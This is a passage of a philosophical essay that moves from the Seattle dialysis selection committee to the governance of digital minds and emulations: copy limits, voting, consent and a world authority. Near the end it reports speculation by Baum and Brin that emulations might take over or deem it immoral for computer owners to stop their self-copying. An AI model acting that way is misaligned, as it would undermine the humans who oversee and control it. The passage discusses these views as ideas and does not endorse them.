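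Selling cryonics places selects people by ability to pay, which Persad and colleagues reject for scarce life-saving treatment. It also favours people who have heard of cryonics and think it might work. But one customer doesn't usually take another's place, so the unfairness is that some people can't afford to join. If demand ever exceeded the number of places, someone would have to choose between dying people, as a committee in Seattle did in the 1960s.

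### Seven citizens and three machines

In March 1960 a machinist named Clyde Shields, who was dying of kidney failure, received a plastic tube that let doctors connect him repeatedly to an artificial kidney. Belding Scribner's invention made a fatal disease treatable, and Shields lived another 11 years. But when Seattle's dialysis centre opened in January 1962, it had three machines and could treat only about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought* (2010).

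The local medical society asked seven unpaid, anonymous citizens to choose the patients. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Doctors first ruled out anyone they considered medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and advised the committee to exclude children and people over 45. They gave no other guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one of the doctors told the journalist Shana Alexander (1962), whose article in *Life* magazine made the committee famous.

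The members decided to consider each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential. They also limited treatment to residents of Washington state, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. That rule eliminated their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

Shana Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. They had two places and five candidates: a housewife with two children, a chemist, an accountant, an aircraft worker with six children and a small businessman with three. The housewife's family couldn't afford to move to Seattle. The chemist and the accountant had the best education, but the banker suggested ruling them out because they had provided for their families, who would not burden society. The surgeon took the businessman's church work as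 a sign of "character and moral strength". The lawyer replied that it would also help him endure a lingering death. The committee chose the businessman and the aircraft worker.

The members were using two conflicting standards. The chemist ranked well when they considered what a candidate could contribute by living, but poorly when they considered how much his death would harm others. Alexander concluded that a wise candidate would have many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few other people needed a machine.

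### Who got through

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*, doctors and ethicists later found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of being selected. The minister, John Darrah, said three decades afterwards that the members had never been conscious of such a bias, but that a committee with their backgrounds would naturally lean that way. The members could also be inconsistent. In 1963 an Asian-American man they had rejected as too old came with his lawyer to a committee meeting and pleaded for his life. Shaken, they broke their own age limit and accepted him, though other people over the limit had no such chance.

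Money mattered too. Sanford describes a 1965 television documentary in which patients were expected to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. One small town held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to save its milkman. A war veteran withdrew his application because he didn't want charity from his neighbours.

The committee may have rejected fewer people than its reputation suggests. University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* gives an estimate by Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, that the committee considered 80 medically suitable patients between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60. But Alexander had reported that only about one in 50 people dying of the disease counted as suitable. If both figures applied to the same group, medical screening would have excluded 3,920 of 4,000 dying people and the committee another 20, so the entry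 requirements would have mattered far more than the committee's decisions. The same could be true of a project that excludes people with certain psychiatric diagnoses before selecting for good character.

### No place for Thoreau

In a 1967 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of measuring people by the values of the middle-class suburbs. They wrote that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." Thoreau, the author of *Walden*, would have done badly on almost everything on the committee's list, because he never married, lived for two years in a cabin by a pond and went to jail for refusing to pay a tax.

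The committee's lawyer had already told Alexander something similar. In theory, he thought a person's contribution to society should decide the matter, but he wasn't sure that a great painting or symphony would weigh more with him than the needs of a woman with six children. His doubt shows how easily someone can favour creativity in principle and then vote against it when faced with real candidates. It is an understandable doubt, and he may have been right about the woman.

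Sanders and Dukeminier accepted that wide discretion might have been justified while dialysis was experimental, but they thought justice required a fair and open method once the treatment was known to work. They didn't know which method was best, but they preferred every alternative they considered to comparing patients' social worth case by case. Scribner defended the committee as a "fairly reasonable and simple solution to an impossibly difficult problem", according to the magazine Proto (2020). But the members had discussed drawing straws at their first meeting, and the surgeon almost voted for it. A lottery among medically suitable patients would have been simpler and would have given someone like Thoreau the same chance as everyone else.

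The committee stopped selecting patients in 1971 because state funds, private insurance and donations could by then pay for every suitable patient doctors referred. In October 1972 a new law extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most people with permanent kidney failure. Sanford reports that the kidney programme grew from about 16,000 patients and $229 million in 1974 to 437,000 patients and $23.9 billion in 2007. She also describes draft guidance from 2009 on allocating ventilators in a pandemic. The guidance drew on the Seattle controversy in rejecting overall social worth as a criterion, and called for the public to help set the rules.

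### What a panel for digital minds could learn

A government could pay to preserve everyone, because each person needs it only once. But if it also paid for every copy that anyone wanted, each new copy could ask for more, and the bill would have no limit. A society that preserved everyone would therefore still have to decide which minds to copy.

A panel that looks for care would have trouble finding evidence of character on paper. Suppose one candidate organises church suppers and another lives alone and sends half her income to strangers. The organiser can easily find five people to praise her, but nobody may know about the other woman's giving. Creative candidates may be at an even greater disadvantage, because an odd career can look unreliable until the work succeeds.

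Meeting the candidates would help only up to a point. Seattle's committee saw file numbers instead of names, and one member, a housewife, wished she could form a personal impression of the patients. But the one man the members did meet got his place partly because he was there in person. A project that has its finalists live with researchers, as Feygin and colleagues propose, would learn much more about them, but it would also give charming finalists more time to win the researchers over.

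A living donor whom a panel rejects for emulation loses much less than a patient who was rejected for dialysis in Seattle. But bias in choosing a mind to copy could have a much wider effect, because one choice could fill a million places instead of one place on a dialysis machine.

### Could a democracy regulate copying?

The bioethicist James Hughes thought governments should control an economy of emulations. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he called the future in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected, and their emails became Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on “The Crack of a Future Dawn”*. Hughes wanted to redistribute wealth, restrict copying and slow the transition if it came too fast. He suggested banning work weeks longer than 50 hours and requiring emulations to spend at least 30% of their processing time on themselves.

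Hanson denied being a libertarian or opposing regulation. He had begun with a lightly regulated economy because it was the simplest case to analyse. He then asked Hughes whom he wanted to take from and whom he wanted to help. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you." But if a lineage has a million copies with $1 each and a human has $50,000, the human is rich compared with each copy but much poorer than the lineage as a whole. Hughes later agreed that this was a really serious problem.

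They also disagreed about whether people who don't yet exist should count. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so a limit on copying wrongs nobody. Hanson leaned towards counting possible people as well. On his view, a law that raises wages by preventing billions of worthwhile lives does enormous harm, even if everyone alive votes for it.

Hanson's main practical objection was that people would evade regulation. Suppose an emulation costs $1 a year to run, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't report him. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

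Hughes replied that countries don't abandon labour laws because some employers break them, and that better technology could make enforcement cheaper. He compared this to speeding. If cameras caught every speeding driver, voters could choose whether to raise the limit or keep it and save lives. The comparison is useful but limited, because a digital mind, unlike a driver, could multiply into a million offenders before it was penalised. Both men agreed that a region without wage laws would undermine wage laws elsewhere, so regulation would need some form of global governance.

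Bostrom and Shulman (2023) likewise argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, a digital inspector could report whether it found a crime and then forget the search, much like the treaty inspectors Shulman described.

Even a successful minimum wage law would select among minds. If a mind costs $1 an hour to run and the legal minimum is $3, employers will hire only minds whose work is worth at least $3. The law would protect the minds that found work, but it would do nothing for a caring or creative mind whose work employers valued at $2. A government that wanted such minds to exist would also have to subsidise them.

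### When one lineage outvotes a city

Copying also threatens the elections that are supposed to control it. In a city with 600,000 voters, one emulation, Mara, might want to abolish the parks. If she can double her copies every week, she will have more than a million after 20 weeks. At $1 an hour each, running 600,001 copies for the hour it takes to vote would cost about $600,000. She wouldn't have to bribe or persuade anyone, since the copies would start out with her opinions.

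*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Mara and all her copies would then have one vote between them, so she would gain nothing by copying herself before an election. But after 20 years the copies might have different jobs, friends and views about parks, and they would still have to share that vote because the original Mara copied herself.

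A city could give each copy a full vote after 18 years. It would have to count calendar years, because a copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week. A lineage could still make many copies and wait for them to get the vote. Running 600,001 copies for 18 years at $1 an hour each would cost about $95 billion, but the copies might earn that much by working.

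Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. The city's residents would easily control the first, and Mara's lineage would easily control the second. If every law needed both chambers, her copies couldn't seize the residents' homes, but the residents could also stop the copies from gaining new rights. Neither this nor vote-sharing would do much about a company that builds a million minds with different personalities and the same political loyalty. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce supporters for any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who creates such minds.

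Giving copies weaker votes doesn't mean they matter less. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for seeming to conflate two reasons why digital minds might outweigh humans: each one might benefit more from resources, or there might be more of them. Only the second reason applies to Mara's copies. Each has the same stake in the city as any other resident, so the case for limiting their votes has to rest on how easily someone could abuse copying.

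*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects more broadly that Bostrom and Shulman are adapting human rights to a world in which the ideas behind them may no longer make sense. Hughes similarly called the separate, continuous individual a "consensual myth" on which liberal democracy depends. This is a serious problem for voting, which requires counting persons, but less of a problem for a ban on torture, which requires only that someone can be hurt.

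### The freedom to reproduce

Most democracies let people have as many children as they like, and many help to support those children. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some people would have far more children than they could support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would limit reproduction if humans could do this, so it may be fair to limit it for digital minds that can reproduce this quickly.

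Suppose a government has $20 billion a year for a basic income and pays $20,000 to each of a million people. If digital minds increase the number of recipients to 100 million, each gets $200. A digital mind that is very cheap to run might be able to live on that, but no human could. Paying humans more would protect them, but this would mean treating minds with equal needs unequally.

Shulman and Bostrom mention two possible limits on copying. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or the state might issue a fixed number of permits. A bond would prevent people from creating minds they couldn't support, but it would favour the rich. Permits could go to anyone, so the government would have to decide who deserved them, hold a lottery or sell them. A state that only wanted to limit the number of minds would therefore also be choosing among them.

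### What an original can agree to

Letting people decide for themselves gets complicated when the decision creates someone else. Suppose Nora, an accountant, agrees on Monday to have a copy of herself audit tax returns for ten years and then end. On Tuesday the copy wakes up, remembers agreeing and realises that she is the one who has to do it.

There is a case for holding her to the agreement. She has the memories and values of the person who made it, and people often bind their future selves, for instance by taking out a mortgage. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two recent copies may resemble each other more than a person resembles herself decades earlier. They suggest that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities.

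But someone who takes out a mortgage also gets the house. If the original Nora keeps the copy's wages, the copy spends ten years doing tax returns and gets none of the money. Nora is then consenting on behalf of someone whose interests conflict with hers. A fairer rule would let her consent to being scanned and to starting the copy, but give the copy the right to quit. That right would be worth little if quitting meant deletion, so the law might also have to guarantee the copy some running time, or at least storage.

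Consent can fail to protect workers even when all of them give it sincerely. Suppose an employer offers miserable work to 1,000 digital minds and only one accepts. If that one then makes a million copies of itself, all the workers have agreed to a job that 99.9% of the minds first asked refused. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They would require informed consent from any AI capable of giving it, but don't think consent is always enough. They also want people to avoid making minds whose lives would probably be wretched, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

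Editing makes matters worse, because an operator can change a mind until it agrees. As one safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman propose letting an earlier saved state of the mind examine the results and veto them. Nora's saved state might notice, for example, that the new Nora no longer cares about her sister. This protects her only if the operator hasn't also tampered with the saved state.

People who arrange their own preservation face a more distant version of the same problem. Giulio Prisco, who hoped cryonics would preserve him until uploading was possible, warned in his comment on the Hanson-Hughes debate that a restored person might wake up as a slave in a data-processing farm, along with millions of copies.

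### Should digital minds take over the decision?

Digital minds might eventually know more about their own lives than any human panel could. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, the risk researcher Seth Baum considers whether people should allow them to become powerful at all. Baum doubts that humans could keep up with emulations, which could run fast and make many copies of themselves. He thinks Hanson is too optimistic in expecting some humans to live on their investments, because clever emulations would find a way to take that income as well.

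Baum worries most that emulations might not be conscious. If they replaced humanity, the emotions and experiences that make life worth living could disappear. He sees some reason to expect them to be conscious, but the science is unsettled. He is also unsure how well they would manage the planet. Because they think fast, they might find solutions to climate change or nuclear war in time. But if they all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill them all.

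Baum concludes that people should be extremely cautious, and that there is a case for delaying research that leads towards uploading. He acknowledges that the same research helps medicine and many other fields, and that its near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks. The possibility that emulations aren't conscious is a strong reason not to let them replace us, but a much weaker reason to exclude them from decisions, because if they are conscious, they will have the most to lose from a bad choice.

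Managing well wouldn't by itself give emulations the right to choose who exists. They would also have a conflict of interest. If the first thousand emulations chose the next million, they might sincerely conclude that the world needed more people like themselves. In his comment on the Hanson-Hughes debate, the writer David Brin predicted that emulations would think it moral to copy themselves whenever they could, and immoral for the computers' owners to stop them.

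Humans could try to prevent this by designing digital minds that want to protect human rights. Shulman and Bostrom think this might be permissible, but they compare it to genetically engineering children's loyalties, which many people would find disturbing. They note that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave their child's genes alone. This defence applies to newly designed AI systems, but an emulation already has a person's preferences, which its makers would have to change.

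### A world authority with limited powers

Bostrom's singleton could stop competition from filling the world with whichever minds copy fastest, which no city or country can do, but people would have to trust it. Hughes welcomed Bostrom's attempt to find a solution but doubted that most people would want to live under a despot or a superintelligent AI. When another participant in the email discussion proposed letting a friendly AI keep the peace, Hughes answered that if nobody could replace the AI, the arrangement would be a benevolent monarchy.

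A singleton (a single world authority) that chose minds itself could make the same mistakes as the Seattle committee and would be far less likely to discover them. The committee's choices looked reasonable to its members until outsiders read about them. Those outsiders could publish criticism, campaign for public money and compare Seattle with other cities. A singleton could allow criticism too, but its critics would have no place that had chosen differently to compare it with.

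Suppose each chooser has an independent 10% chance of adopting a terrible criterion. If 100 regions choose separately, about ten will adopt one, and the others can learn from their mistakes. If one authority chooses for everyone, there is a 10% chance that the whole world adopts one. Separate regions are safer only if the minds selected in a bad region can't spread to the others. If one of the ten selects minds that do nothing but multiply, they may eventually overwhelm the other 99 regions.

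This is a reason to give a world authority power over how fast minds multiply but not over which minds exist. It could limit the size of each lineage and forbid torture, and let people and governments choose which minds to create within those limits. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially choices that might remove people's wish to reverse them. A limit of 1,000 copies per lineage could therefore expire after ten years unless the authority renewed it. The authority would still need the power to inspect every computer that could run a mind, and a later ruler could use the same inspections to find and delete minds he disliked.
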